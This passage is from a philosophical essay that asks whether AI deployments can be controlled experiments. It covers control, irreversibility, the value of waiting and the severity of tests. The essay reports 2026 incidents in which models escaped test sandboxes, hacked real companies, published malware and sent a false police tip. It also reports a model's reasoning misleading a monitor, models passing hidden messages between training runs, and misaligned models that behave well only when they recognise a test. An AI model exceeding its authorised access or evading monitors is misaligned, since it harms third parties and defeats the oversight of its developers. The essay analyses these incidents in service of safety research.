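3. Other people inside the system have their own ideas of what it is for, and try to redesign parts of it from within.
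4. So the idea of one control centre outside the system becomes highly problematic.

AI developers are also insiders because they use their own models to build and check the next ones. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reported that models used internally increasingly shape and monitor the development of their successors, and that by June 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's internal code. The article warns that a capable enough model could hide inconvenient results or steer researchers towards dead ends. Even without such intent, a model that helps write both the next model's training code and the tests for it could make the same mistake in both.

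There is already evidence of a related weakness in monitoring. Unlike a chemist's thermometer, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can be misled by it. In 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published that September, examined whether the company's monitors would have caught the break-ins. Some of the monitors judge a model by the reasoning it writes down as it works. They would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was happening in a simulation.

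Control is still possible when an experiment includes insiders. Patients in drug trials skip doses and nurses depart from protocols, so researchers compare everyone assigned to the drug with everyone who was not, whatever they did afterwards. Control depends on whether an insider can alter the assignment or the measurement. A hospital that buys a model and lets half of its wards use it may be able to prevent the model from altering either. This is harder for a developer whose model helps to write the tests and read the results. The developer can bring in outsiders, as Anthropic did when it gave METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wide access to its transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR can check Anthropic's account of the break-ins, but nobody can now control the conditions under which they happened.

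### When controlling the parts is not enough

Emergent behaviour belongs to a whole system and does not reduce to the behaviour of its parts. Kroes argues that if complex socio-technical systems behave this way, controlling every part would not give anyone complete control of the whole. People often cite blackouts in power grids as an example, though Kroes does not commit himself to that example.

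This argument is hard to reconcile with Kroes's own account of control, in which the experimenter never controls the outcome. Emergent behaviour seems to be an outcome. If a researcher runs a thousand trading agents in an artificial market and prices crash, the crash is a finding, and the researcher may still have controlled the experiment. Emergence threatens control only if it affects the conditions of the experiment or the means of stopping it.

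In one of OpenAI's September incidents, models in training discovered that they could leave messages in an internal software store, and communicated this way between separate runs. Agents used each other's notes to improve their answers. OpenAI concluded that this could undermine the assumption that its training and evaluation examples are independent. Each run should have started without knowledge of the others, so the agents had changed the starting conditions of later runs. A thousand runs whose agents share notes also give less evidence than a thousand separate ones. A company can close such a channel inside its own systems, but would have much more trouble doing so among agents that use the public internet.

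### Systems that adapt

Kroes was writing about technology in general. Van de Poel (2023), in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, argues that AI systems are harder to control than older socio-technical systems because they contain artificial agents with properties that only the humans in a system used to have. These agents can change how they operate without human interference (autonomy). They also act on their surroundings and pick up signals from them (interactivity). Together, these properties let them adjust how they work to what they encounter (adaptivity).

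Van de Poel traces unintended consequences to three causes. Developers may have been careless, they may have lacked knowledge that reasonable care would not have given them, or the consequences may not yet have been determined because they depended on later events and choices. He calls the last cause indeterminacy, and thinks that it and unavoidable ignorance affect AI systems more than traditional ones. If he is right, even with a complete list of an AI system's initial conditions, a developer could predict less about it than an engineer with the equivalent list could predict about a beam, because the system's state in six months depends partly on what it encounters in the meantime.

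His description fits some AI systems better than others. A typical chatbot's weights change when the developer releases a new version, not as people talk to it, so the developer can know exactly when they changed. Use does change the material the model works from, such as the conversation, the files it opens and any notes it has stored. A short exchange adds little to this material, but an agent that works alone for days may accumulate a great deal that nobody has read.

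Van de Poel admits that the future of a self-learning system may be determined but unknown. He also wants engineers to preserve some kinds of openness. He thinks a switch that forces a chain saw's user to keep both hands on the saw is worth the loss of freedom, but that AI systems must leave people room to step in when something unexpected happens. He recommends monitoring how a system evolves and storing earlier versions, so that people can correct its course even if they didn't foresee it.

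### Tests that became deployments

When developers release a system, they do not set the conditions it runs in. In several incidents in 2026, developers had set the conditions of a test, or thought they had, but their models still acted on the outside world.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that, during a test of hacking ability, models running without their usual guardrails had used a previously unknown flaw to escape from an isolated environment. The models had then broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, including the answers to the test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that it was as if a new aeroplane had fallen out of the sky on a test flight and landed on people who were not even passengers.

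Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic found a fourth case in August. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

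In October Anthropic reported more unintended actions on live websites. These were less serious than the earlier ones but happened outside hacking tests. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* summarises them. The table compares three of Anthropic's cases.

| Test | What Anthropic meant to rule out | What remained possible | What Anthropic changed |
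|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises against fictional companies | Any contact with the internet | An error in the set-up left the internet within reach, and the prompts set no limits on where to look | Checks on isolation before each test, explicit limits in every prompt, live monitoring that can end a run |
| Example tasks on randomly selected webpages | Logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases, anything destructive | Sending ordinary forms, including a police tip form | Ended the test process and added a validation step |
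| Filling in a practice copy of a government form | Submitting the real form | The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the real form was still there | Cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations |

In the hacking exercises, the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Neither Anthropic nor the outside partner that built the exercises knew this was false. One model attacked a company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target, and copied several hundred rows of data. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published malicious software in a public software library. The software was there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. A third model broke into a company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The first two victims that Anthropic was able to reach had not noticed anything.

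These were effectively deployments, though nobody intended them, since the models were working among people who had no part in the test. They also show that setting an experiment's initial conditions includes checking that they hold. Anthropic conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the set-up ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if someone has misconfigured the environment and made the claim false.

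Better isolation would not have prevented every case. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for one test, and the model took unauthorised actions there too. Anthropic's automated test on randomly chosen webpages also needed the live web. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, which carries an ABC News report, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote to the Philadelphia police on 18 July that it recalled seeing someone near the scene of an unsolved killing. The police site flagged the message as spam. Anthropic discovered the message on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* adds that the company had ended the test by then. Choosing the webpages at random gave Anthropic a wide variety of starting conditions, but nobody looked at what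 they were.

Anthropic learned more from rerunning the incidents than from the incidents alone. In July it noted that only the newest of the three models had stopped on recognising a real target, and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better, but warned that the cases were "not part of a controlled, experimental comparison". By September its researchers had restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts, sometimes after editing the evidence they saw. The newest model continued its attack in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Mythos 5 mostly continued even when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a company in one of the incidents, went ahead much less often once it saw signs that nobody had authorised the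 attack.

In the reruns, Anthropic could set the model's starting point almost word for word, which no one can do in a public release, but the reruns were less realistic. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about what they would do on the real internet.

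### What a comparison can balance

People who run field trials do not set most of the starting conditions. An agronomist comparing two fertilisers does not choose last year's weeds or next month's rain, but can balance them by assigning the fertilisers to plots at random. Kroes accepts this as control and quotes a textbook chapter that calls the control group the "first and most straightforward type of control".

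So premise (2) can be true without helping the sceptic. Suppose a company gives a new model to a random half of its million customers and leaves the rest on the old one. The company does not know who the customers are, what they will ask, or what a rival will launch that week, but these unknowns affect both halves about equally. If the customers with the new model ask for fewer corrections, the new model is the likely reason. To rule out a controlled experiment, the sceptic would have to say that nobody fixes *or balances* the initial conditions, and the company has balanced them.

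A comparison also greatly weakens Kroes's arguments. The company does not need everyone to agree on what a chatbot is for if it measures the same thing in both groups. Both groups will include disobedient users. A study that assigns whole offices at random can detect when a new model leads an office's staff to behave in a way that no one could have predicted from any single employee.

The conditions nobody set still limit how far the result applies. Kroes cites the worry that field experiments may be too individual and unstable for their lessons to transfer to other places. A 2022 trial of a chatbot among people who had never used one might be sound but provide little evidence about the same chatbot today. The company also has to keep both versions unchanged during the trial, or change both in the same way.

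When a company releases a model to everyone at once, there is no comparison group facing the same unknown conditions. If schoolwork improves afterwards, the model may be the cause, but so may a new exam, a rival's product or pupils' growing experience with older chatbots. For some effects, withholding the model from half the users would still not provide a valid comparison. If employers stop hiring junior translators, or the police stop trusting online tips, the change also affects people who have never used the model, so their outcomes cannot show what would have happened without it. The lack of control over initial conditions counts against calling a release a controlled experiment in these cases, where no valid comparison exists.

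## Effects that cannot be undone

The sceptic's third premise is that the effects of a release are partly irreversible. Taken literally, this is also true of laboratory experiments. A chemist cannot unburn a sample, and a person who has taken a trial drug cannot go back to never having taken it. The premise helps the sceptic only if releases have lasting effects of a kind that stops people from experimenting. It is also ambiguous, because calling an effect irreversible may mean that people cannot stop it, cannot repair it, or cannot make up for it.

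### Stopping, restoring and compensating

Suppose a hospital finds errors in the discharge letters a model has been writing for two years. It can switch the model off in an afternoon, but restoring the earlier way of working takes longer because the hospital has dismissed its typists and its youngest doctors have never written such a letter. If a wrong dose in one letter destroyed a patient's kidney, the hospital can pay damages but cannot reverse the injury.

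In *Reversible Experiments*, a 2015 article on burying radioactive waste, the philosopher Bergen calls a technology reversible if people can both stop it and undo its undesirable consequences. An AI developer that can shut down its servers meets only the first condition. *Experimenting with Nuclear Waste*, a set of slides based on Bergen's article, lists four strategies for meeting the second, which are remediation, reconstruction, containment and compensation. But containment only keeps a harm from spreading, and compensation leaves the harm in place and gives the victim something else. Money may fully make up for a week's lost wages, but it does very little to make up for a death.

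As the buckled beam showed, an experimenter must be able to stop an experiment but need not be able to undo its effects. Kroes adds that lasting social changes matter to whether a technology is morally acceptable, so a release that permanently changes how children learn to write might be wrong and still be an experiment. An effect that removes the experimenter's ability to stop matters more to the sceptic's argument, because it conflicts directly with premise (1).

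### What stays behind after a release

Releasing a model's weights cannot be undone. Once people have downloaded them, they keep their copies even if the developer deletes its own. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2. The model card, the document that describes a model and its risks, warned that attackers could retrain the models to remove their refusals, and that OpenAI would then have no way to add safeguards or revoke access.

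OpenAI could not correct a mistake after releasing the weights of gpt-oss, so its researchers first tried to make the most dangerous version themselves. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how they trained the model to be as capable as possible at biological threats and at hacking. The result was still weaker than o3, a model OpenAI kept on its servers and had already judged below its threshold for high risk in both areas. The test was sensible, and the researchers could repeat it as often as they liked. But it covered only what skilled people could do with the weights in 2025. Anyone who kept a copy can try again with later methods, and OpenAI cannot withdraw the copy if they succeed.

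Knowledge spreads in a similar way but is even harder to retrieve, because nobody can find and delete it as they could a file. A fraudster who has learned from a chatbot how to write a convincing letter from a bank still knows how after the company closes the account. Irreversible effects are not necessarily harmful, though. Much of the knowledge that outlasts a release is welcome, such as the algebra a pupil has learned from a chatbot.

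A release also changes the material from which later models learn. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, points out that developers train language models on people's writing, while the models reduce people's incentive to write. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a model on the output of the one before. The rarer features of the original data disappeared first, and eventually the output bore little resemblance to the original data. Developers can reduce this danger by keeping human writing in the mix, but they have to be able to recognise it. For the related problem of forged historical records, Gans suggests a digital library with unalterable time stamps, so that readers can check whether a document is older than the tools that could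 have faked it. The library would preserve part of the earlier state only if someone built it in time.

Some evidence of lost skills comes from medicine. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres began using AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compares examinations that doctors there carried out without the AI before and after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these patients in the three months before the AI arrived and 22.4% in the three months after. They may have lost the habit of searching for themselves, although the patients in the two periods may also have differed. The study doesn't show that the loss is permanent, and doctors who once had a skill could probably regain it with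 practice. It would be harder to restore a skill that a whole generation had never learned, especially after the people who could teach it had retired.

When an institution rebuilds itself around a tool, people can usually reverse the change, but doing so gets harder every year. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, report that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption is moving faster than the ability to guard against the risks. An operator that has made a model part of its core functions cannot switch it off without replacing it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, suggest that once secondary schools use ChatGPT, it may be impossible to roll back even if it clearly harms learning. They offer this as a plausible reason for an assumption in their model, without evidence from schools.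 Gans cites a precedent in nuclear power, where military criteria decided which reactor designs the industry developed, and later engineers inherited the choice. He warns that if developers all pursue one kind of AI, regulators who discover its harms may find that no safer kind is ready to replace it.

Death is the clearest case, because neither withdrawing a system nor paying damages can reverse it. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit filed in August 2025, the parents of a sixteen-year-old alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denied having caused it. The company has since withdrawn GPT-4o, the model he had been using, and a court can award the family damages.

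### Another beam

Controlled experiments can involve effects that cannot be undone, even death. Trials of heart attack treatments often use the number of deaths as their main result. An ethics board may stop such a trial early, and running one without good justification is a grave wrong, but the permanence of the deaths does not disqualify it as an experiment.

An experimenter who destroys or permanently alters the thing under test can still compare it with similar things and repeat the test on them. In Kroes's example of the buckled beam, the engineer cannot straighten the beam but does not need to. If someone doubts the result, the engineer can repeat the test on another beam of the same steel and length. Carmakers do the same when they crash cars into walls.

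The same reasoning applies to many deployments. Suppose an education ministry gives a chatbot to 200 schools chosen at random from 400. The pupils in those schools can never go back to not having used a chatbot, but the ministry can still compare them with pupils in the other 200 schools, and can repeat the trial elsewhere the following year. The ministry cannot, however, give a school the chatbot, take it away and treat the following months as if the pupils had never used it. What they learned carries over, so the ministry has to use different schools for the comparison.

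An experiment can be possible even when there is only one object to study. A doctor whose patient has a rare disease can alternate a painkiller with a dummy pill for several weeks, as long as each dose wears off before the next one. The problem arises when the object is the only one of its kind and the experiment permanently changes it, because the experimenter can then neither test a second object nor restore the first.

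Some changes caused by a release cannot be undone. Developers train their models on a single stock of public writing, and a country holds its first election with cheap AI-made propaganda only once. Researchers can still compare the years before a release with the years after it, but much else will have changed too.

Whether an object is unique depends on the question being asked about it. OpenAI could test what an attacker might make of gpt-oss by retraining as many copies as it wanted. But it could publish the weights for the first time only once, and it had no separate society in which to test how people would behave once copies were everywhere.

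A developer can also use up the untouched cases that later researchers would need for comparison. Each year there are fewer schools whose pupils have never used a chatbot, and a release to everyone at once leaves no unexposed group. So premise (3) does support the sceptic in some cases, but the sceptic has to show that the release permanently alters something for which no adequate substitute exists, not just that it has lasting effects.

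### The one-attempt argument

Humanity is the most extreme example of a unique object. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people will get only one attempt at building a superhuman AI safely. They claim that developers grow modern AI systems through training and cannot specify or check what the systems will end up pursuing. At some point, a system may be capable enough to kill everyone if its goals conflict with human survival. Engineers can learn from failures before that point, but a failure after it would leave nobody to improve the methods, so they have to work the first time anyone uses them on such a system.

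Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground for years, but they cannot retrieve it after launch to replace a faulty valve, and conditions in space differ from those in the test chamber. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers learn a lot from weaker systems, but deny that developers can be confident the lessons will apply to a dangerous one, because none of the systems studied could have won a conflict with humans. A weak system might behave well because its goals are harmless or because it has no way to achieve harmful ones, and developers should expect different behavior from its stronger successor depending on which is true.

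OpenAI's case for iterative deployment relies on each model being enough like the last for lessons to carry over. The break-ins of 2026 can be cited for or against that case. Developers found dangerous behaviour while its consequences were small and changed their practices, which is how iterative deployment should work. But they learned about systems that people could still investigate and shut down, and those lessons may not carry over to systems that people can't.

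Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reject the worldview behind the one-attempt argument, though they do not discuss the argument by name. They call this worldview technological determinism, the view that superintelligence will transform society by itself and overcome any obstacles. They observe that many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics hold this view. They themselves expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will change more slowly and so determine how fast society is transformed. If they are right, AI will reach society through many separate decisions, and people can notice mistakes in some of them before making the rest.

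They also deny that safety depends on a single method. Making a model's goals match its developers' intentions is only one of the defences they recommend, and they consider resilience the most neglected. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. For example, a hospital that can run on paper for a week is resilient to a cyberattack even if nobody foresaw it. With enough defences of this kind, no single one would have to work perfectly the first time, because a dangerous system would have to get past all of them.

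The slow pace of organisations is only a partial answer to the argument, because someone who wants to do harm need not wait for them. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay published on the same website, accepts this about human attackers. It says that the danger of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how resilient society is. An AI system pursuing its own goals would be in the attacker's position, so the reply to Yudkowsky and Soares has to rest on resilience. Resilience here can mean the ability to recover from an attack or the ability to withstand one. Only the second could help against extinction, since nobody would be left to recover, and it would help only if defences improve as quickly as AI systems do.

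Much therefore depends on how suddenly a system could go from easy to stop to impossible to stop. AI that automates AI research might make the change sudden, and Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously and have made measuring it one of their main projects. They see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. In their first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers produced by leading AI agents. This is evidence about the agents they tested, and it would be risky to rely on it for long. They plan to repeat the evaluations regularly as models improve.

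If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a company could not run a controlled experiment on whether a superhuman AI will kill everyone, but it could still run one on other questions, such as whether a new chatbot gives better tax advice than the old one.

### What waiting is worth

When a mistake would be permanent, it may be better to wait and learn more. Economists call the value of doing so quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed the idea for decisions such as whether to build on wild land, and Claude Henry developed it independently in the same year. Cutting down a forest cannot be undone, so preserving it for now keeps the choice open, which is valuable if people will know more by the time they choose.

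Suppose that releasing a model to everyone earns society 1 this year. Next year the model will either earn society another 4 or lose it 5, with equal odds, and nobody yet knows which. If the release is irreversible, its expected value is 1 + ½ × 4 − ½ × 5, or 0.5. This is more than zero, so a planner who compares only the average gains and losses will release the model.

Now suppose the planner will learn the truth by next year whether or not the model is released, perhaps because researchers are studying it in a laboratory. A planner who waits loses this year's benefit of 1 but can release the model next year if the news is good and shelve it if not. Waiting is worth ½ × 4, or 2, four times as much as releasing now.

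If the planner can learn the truth only by releasing the system, waiting provides no new information. Next year the planner will face the same even odds of gaining 4 or losing 5, an average loss of 0.5, and will not release it. Waiting is then worth 0, and releasing now is better.

The planner could also release the model to a tenth of the population. Suppose this is irreversible for those people but enough to reveal the truth. The small release earns 0.1 this year. If the news is good, the planner extends it to everyone next year and gains 4. If the news is bad, the planner is stuck with a tenth of the harm, which is 0.5. The total is 0.1 + ½ × 4 − ½ × 0.5 = 1.85. The table adds a fourth option, a release to everyone that the planner can undo completely and without loss.

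| Choice this year | Value if the truth comes out anyway | Value if only release reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone, irreversibly | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Release to everyone, with the power to undo it | 3 | 3 |
| Release to a tenth, irreversibly | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| Wait | 2 | 0 |

Being able to undo a full release is worth 2.5 here, the difference between the first two rows. If a full release can't be undone, the small release is nearly as good as waiting in one column and much better than every alternative in the other. This assumes that releasing to a tenth of the population is enough to reveal the truth, which it may not be. If the small release revealed nothing, it would be worth only 0.05, because the planner would not extend it and would expect a small loss next year. It is still better than an irreversible full release if it has more than a one in four chance of revealing the truth.

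Economists define quasi-option value in different ways. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, treat it as a correction for planners who overlook that they may learn something. Such a planner values waiting at 0, when it is worth 2 if the truth will emerge even without release. The quasi-option value is therefore 2, and a tax of that size on immediate release would lead the planner to the right decision. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the value of waiting minus the value of the better commitment the planner could make today, either to release or never to release. Release is the better of these and is worth 0.5, so the quasi-option value is 1.5.

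On either definition, an irreversible release can be the right choice. If the release earned 3 this year instead of 1, it would be worth 2.5 in total, and the planner should go ahead without waiting for the news. Writing about building on wild land, Arrow and Fisher argued that irreversibility lowers the benefits of an action, which people should then weigh against the costs as usual. Irreversibility may not be the most important consideration. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered less than valuing the forests' other benefits correctly.

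Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The OECD points out that governments that wait for better climate science avoid spending money they could not get back, but let the planet warm in the meantime. If a model could diagnose cancers that doctors miss, some patients would die in the year that a planner spent waiting. The worked example includes the benefit lost through delay, but sets it at 1. People who oppose delay often think the true figure is much higher.

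It also matters where the information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann accept that the case for some development is stronger if people can learn about it only by starting it. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. But they think this is unusual among the decisions to which economists had applied the idea. Biologists can find out whether a forest contains medicinal plants without cutting it down. AI releases raise questions of both kinds. A laboratory can test whether a model helps with designing a virus, but it probably cannot find out how ten years of chatbots will affect a school.

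### How fast to release

Economists have recently built models of how quickly a society should adopt AI when it may turn out to be harmful. Their conclusions differ, mostly because they make different assumptions about how people learn of the harm and whether people can then reverse the adoption.

Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. A disaster occurs if the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses, and some of the sectors that have switched then cannot switch back. In their model, a sector should therefore adopt the technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss. That loss is the chance of a disaster arriving at that moment, multiplied by the chance that the sector will be stuck and by the damage that being stuck would cause.

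Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that there will ever be one. In their numerical example, that chance starts at 20%, and a disaster, if there is one, takes twenty years on average to arrive. By their formula, the chance falls to about 8% after twenty years without a disaster and to about 3% after forty. They also assume that half the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it, and that the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to start with the least dangerous sectors and take about forty years to reach the last.

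Adoption should take even longer if the technology improves faster. When Acemoglu and Lensman raise its growth rate from 2.6% to 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost sixty years. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster improvement increases the harm from being unable to abandon it. Faster growth also gives the distant future more weight, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. This result holds when the possible damage is large. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement favours faster adoption.

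The case for slow adoption depends on the assumption that people learn about the disaster as time passes, regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption for simplicity, but defend it by arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They acknowledge that if early use taught people something, it might be worth trying the technology in a few sectors first.

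Gans reverses the assumption. In his two-period model, people can discover in the first period that a technology is harmful, but only by using it. The chance of discovering the harm equals the share of possible adoption, so people are certain to find out if everyone adopts the technology. If they can also abandon it afterwards, learning is a reason to adopt it faster. Suppose the technology brings a benefit of 1 per period, does damage of 2 if it is harmful, and the second period counts nine-tenths as much as the first. Without learning, a planner should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below 50%. With learning through use, full adoption is worthwhile under Gans's payoff equation up to a chance of about 66%. Above 50%, the planner expects a loss in the first period but learns whether to continue in the second.

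If adoption is irreversible, learning through use has opposite effects on optimists and pessimists. An optimist who would otherwise adopt the technology in full has a reason to hold back and see whether bad news arrives. A pessimist who would otherwise reject it may have a reason to adopt a little to find out whether the pessimism is justified. The planner in the worked example above is pessimistic about next year, and the small release is that planner's best choice when release is the only way to learn the truth.

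Gans doubts, with good reason, that laboratory tests can replace use, because they can detect what a model does directly but not how people will adjust to it. For example, AI might demotivate pupils by making their work harder to assess, and later help them through personal tuition, and no laboratory test would show which effect would be larger. But Gans also assumes in his model that more adoption always gives a clearer signal, and that full adoption gives a perfect one. In practice, the last stage of adoption may make the signal worse, because it leaves no schools without AI for comparison. The case for learning quickly through release therefore depends on people being able to tell what a release has done, which the sceptic disputes.

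In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) consider a developer who is more optimistic than the rest of society about the harm a new system will do, and who cannot be relied on to report its real beliefs. The developer may first release the system to a limited group of users, which they call beta testing. Up to a certain size, a larger group improves the chance of learning something, but it also increases the number of people the system may harm in the meantime. The ideal size therefore depends on how the expected future gain from the information compares with the expected harm of letting one more person use the system now.

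In the model, the best policy is for a regulator to limit the size of the test and then use the results to approve the system or order its withdrawal. Making developers liable for the harm they cause also works if they agree with society about the risks, since a developer that expects to pay for all the harm will test and release exactly as much as society would want. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases too much. Liability also fails if a disaster costs more than the company can pay, and compensation is least adequate for such disasters anyway. Regulators could instead charge a tax in advance and adjust it to each developer's beliefs, but developers would then pretend to be pessimists to pay less.

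This result requires that society can reverse the first release. If it cannot, Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should allow systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbid the rest. But they model irreversibility by giving the second period no weight, which removes any later decision that the test could inform. This describes a release that commits everyone at once, but not one that is permanent for the people who receive it while everyone else can still decide. In the worked example, a release of the latter kind was worth 1.85.

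## When a deployment teaches something

Showing that a deployment is not a controlled experiment does not show that it teaches little. Nobody has randomly assigned people to smoke for thirty years, yet doctors know that smoking causes lung cancer. In *Intervention and Experiment*, Mikhalevich examines studies from across the sciences in which researchers did not intervene at all. She rejects two arguments for the usual preference for intervention, namely that scientists need it to uncover causes and that it leads to better evidence. Deployments differ from these studies because somebody does intervene but controls little else. Still, if scientists can discover causes without intervening, a sceptic cannot assume that evidence is worthless just because it lacks one feature of a laboratory experiment. Some deployments may teach a great deal and others almost nothing, and telling them apart requires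 a measure.

### What a clean pilot is worth

An observation supports a hypothesis to the degree that it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Statisticians call the first probability divided by the second the likelihood ratio. To update on the observation, you multiply the odds you gave the hypothesis beforehand by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the odds don't change, so you learn nothing about the hypothesis from the observation.

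Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new system is unsafe, and pilots it with a small group of users. Nothing goes wrong. A safe system would always give this result, but the pilot would expose an unsafe one only one time in five. Out of 1,000 systems like this, 100 would be unsafe, and 80 of those would pass the pilot along with all 900 safe ones. The chance that the system is unsafe is now 80 in 980, or about 8.2%.

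A pilot with more varied users and closer monitoring might have exposed the danger 95% of the time. Only 5 of the 100 unsafe systems would then pass, and the chance that a system that passed is unsafe would fall to 5 in 905, or about 0.6%. Although both pilots end without incidents, the second gives the developer much stronger evidence that the system is safe.

Neither pilot had a comparison group. Control matters more when an observation has several possible causes, as with the school that adopted a chatbot in the same year it got a new head teacher. Suppose the school's results had a 60% chance of improving if the chatbot helps, and a 50% chance if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is only 1.2, so someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the chatbot helps should raise that to about 55% when the results improve. Control would help by making an improvement less likely if the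 chatbot does nothing.

Some observations have hardly any rival explanations. If an agent deletes a customer's files and the log contains the command, we can identify the cause without a comparison group. Kroes distinguishes qualitative experiments, which show that a phenomenon exists, from quantitative ones, which measure how one quantity depends on another. An ordinary release can serve quite well as a qualitative experiment. It can show that a model can delete files it should have left alone, but it may not show whether customers now lose more files than before.

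But one observed failure does not always outweigh a long clean record. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) finds that their relative weight depends on how common the harm would be. If it would occur on 1% of prompts, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed harm. Below a certain rate, the observed harm carries more evidence than the clean run, and rare harms also require far larger samples. The paper gives the example of drug regulators, who once took the absence of bad reactions in small trials as evidence of safety. Thalidomide was among the failures that followed.

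The chance that a pilot would have exposed the danger is the hardest number to find. A developer can estimate it by planting known faults and counting how many the monitors catch. For instance, some staff could pose as customers with dangerous requests. But this gives a detection rate only for faults like the planted ones, so the developer has to guess the rate for dangers that nobody has imagined.

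The chance of detection also depends on whether the system behaves the same way when someone is testing it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) gives an example of an AI with a 50% chance of being misaligned (having goals its developers did not intend). If it is misaligned, it misbehaves on 1% of inputs. After about a thousand clean tests, the chance that it is misaligned falls from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000. The paper calls this safety case naive because it assumes the AI does not act strategically.

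The result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose a misaligned AI recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those. Only about a hundred of the thousand tests then provide any evidence, and there is still a 27% chance that the AI is misaligned. If it recognises every test, the odds stay even. A model that behaves well only when tested must misbehave somewhere else, so evidence from real use is valuable, provided somebody is looking for it.

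### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) that people have no evidence for a claim if they have done nothing to rule out the ways it could be false. She calls a result "bad evidence, no test" if the method was practically guaranteed to agree with the claim. If a developer releases a model with no channel for complaints, its report that it received none is bad evidence in this sense.

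Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, gives the fuller requirement in two parts:

- (S1) The data agree with the hypothesis.
- (S2) If the hypothesis were false, it would very probably not have passed the test so well.

Both pilots meet (S1), because a clean result agrees with the hypothesis that the system is safe. Only the pilot with a 95% chance of exposing the danger meets (S2), because an unsafe system would have passed the weaker one four times out of five. Mayo (2004) argues more generally that a clean result is a good indication that an error is absent only if the test would very probably have detected it.

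After the weak pilot, the developer can still say that the system is almost 92% likely to be safe, but that probability was already 90% before the pilot began. Mayo separates how probable a claim is from how well people have tested it. Physicists thought the Higgs particle probably existed long before they had tested the claim well, which happened around 2012. A company needs the probability to decide whether to release the system, but judging what the pilot contributed requires knowing how severe a test it was.

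Selecting the data can ruin a test that looks severe. Between 2007 and 2010, more than a hundred cancer patients joined trials at Duke University that used a computer model to choose their chemotherapy. The model seemed to have passed a check against separate data, but its developers had removed over half of the original samples, keeping only those that fitted it best. Researchers at another centre kept the test data separate and found the predictions no better than chance. An AI company would make the same mistake if it discarded user reports its staff found implausible and judged a release by the rest.

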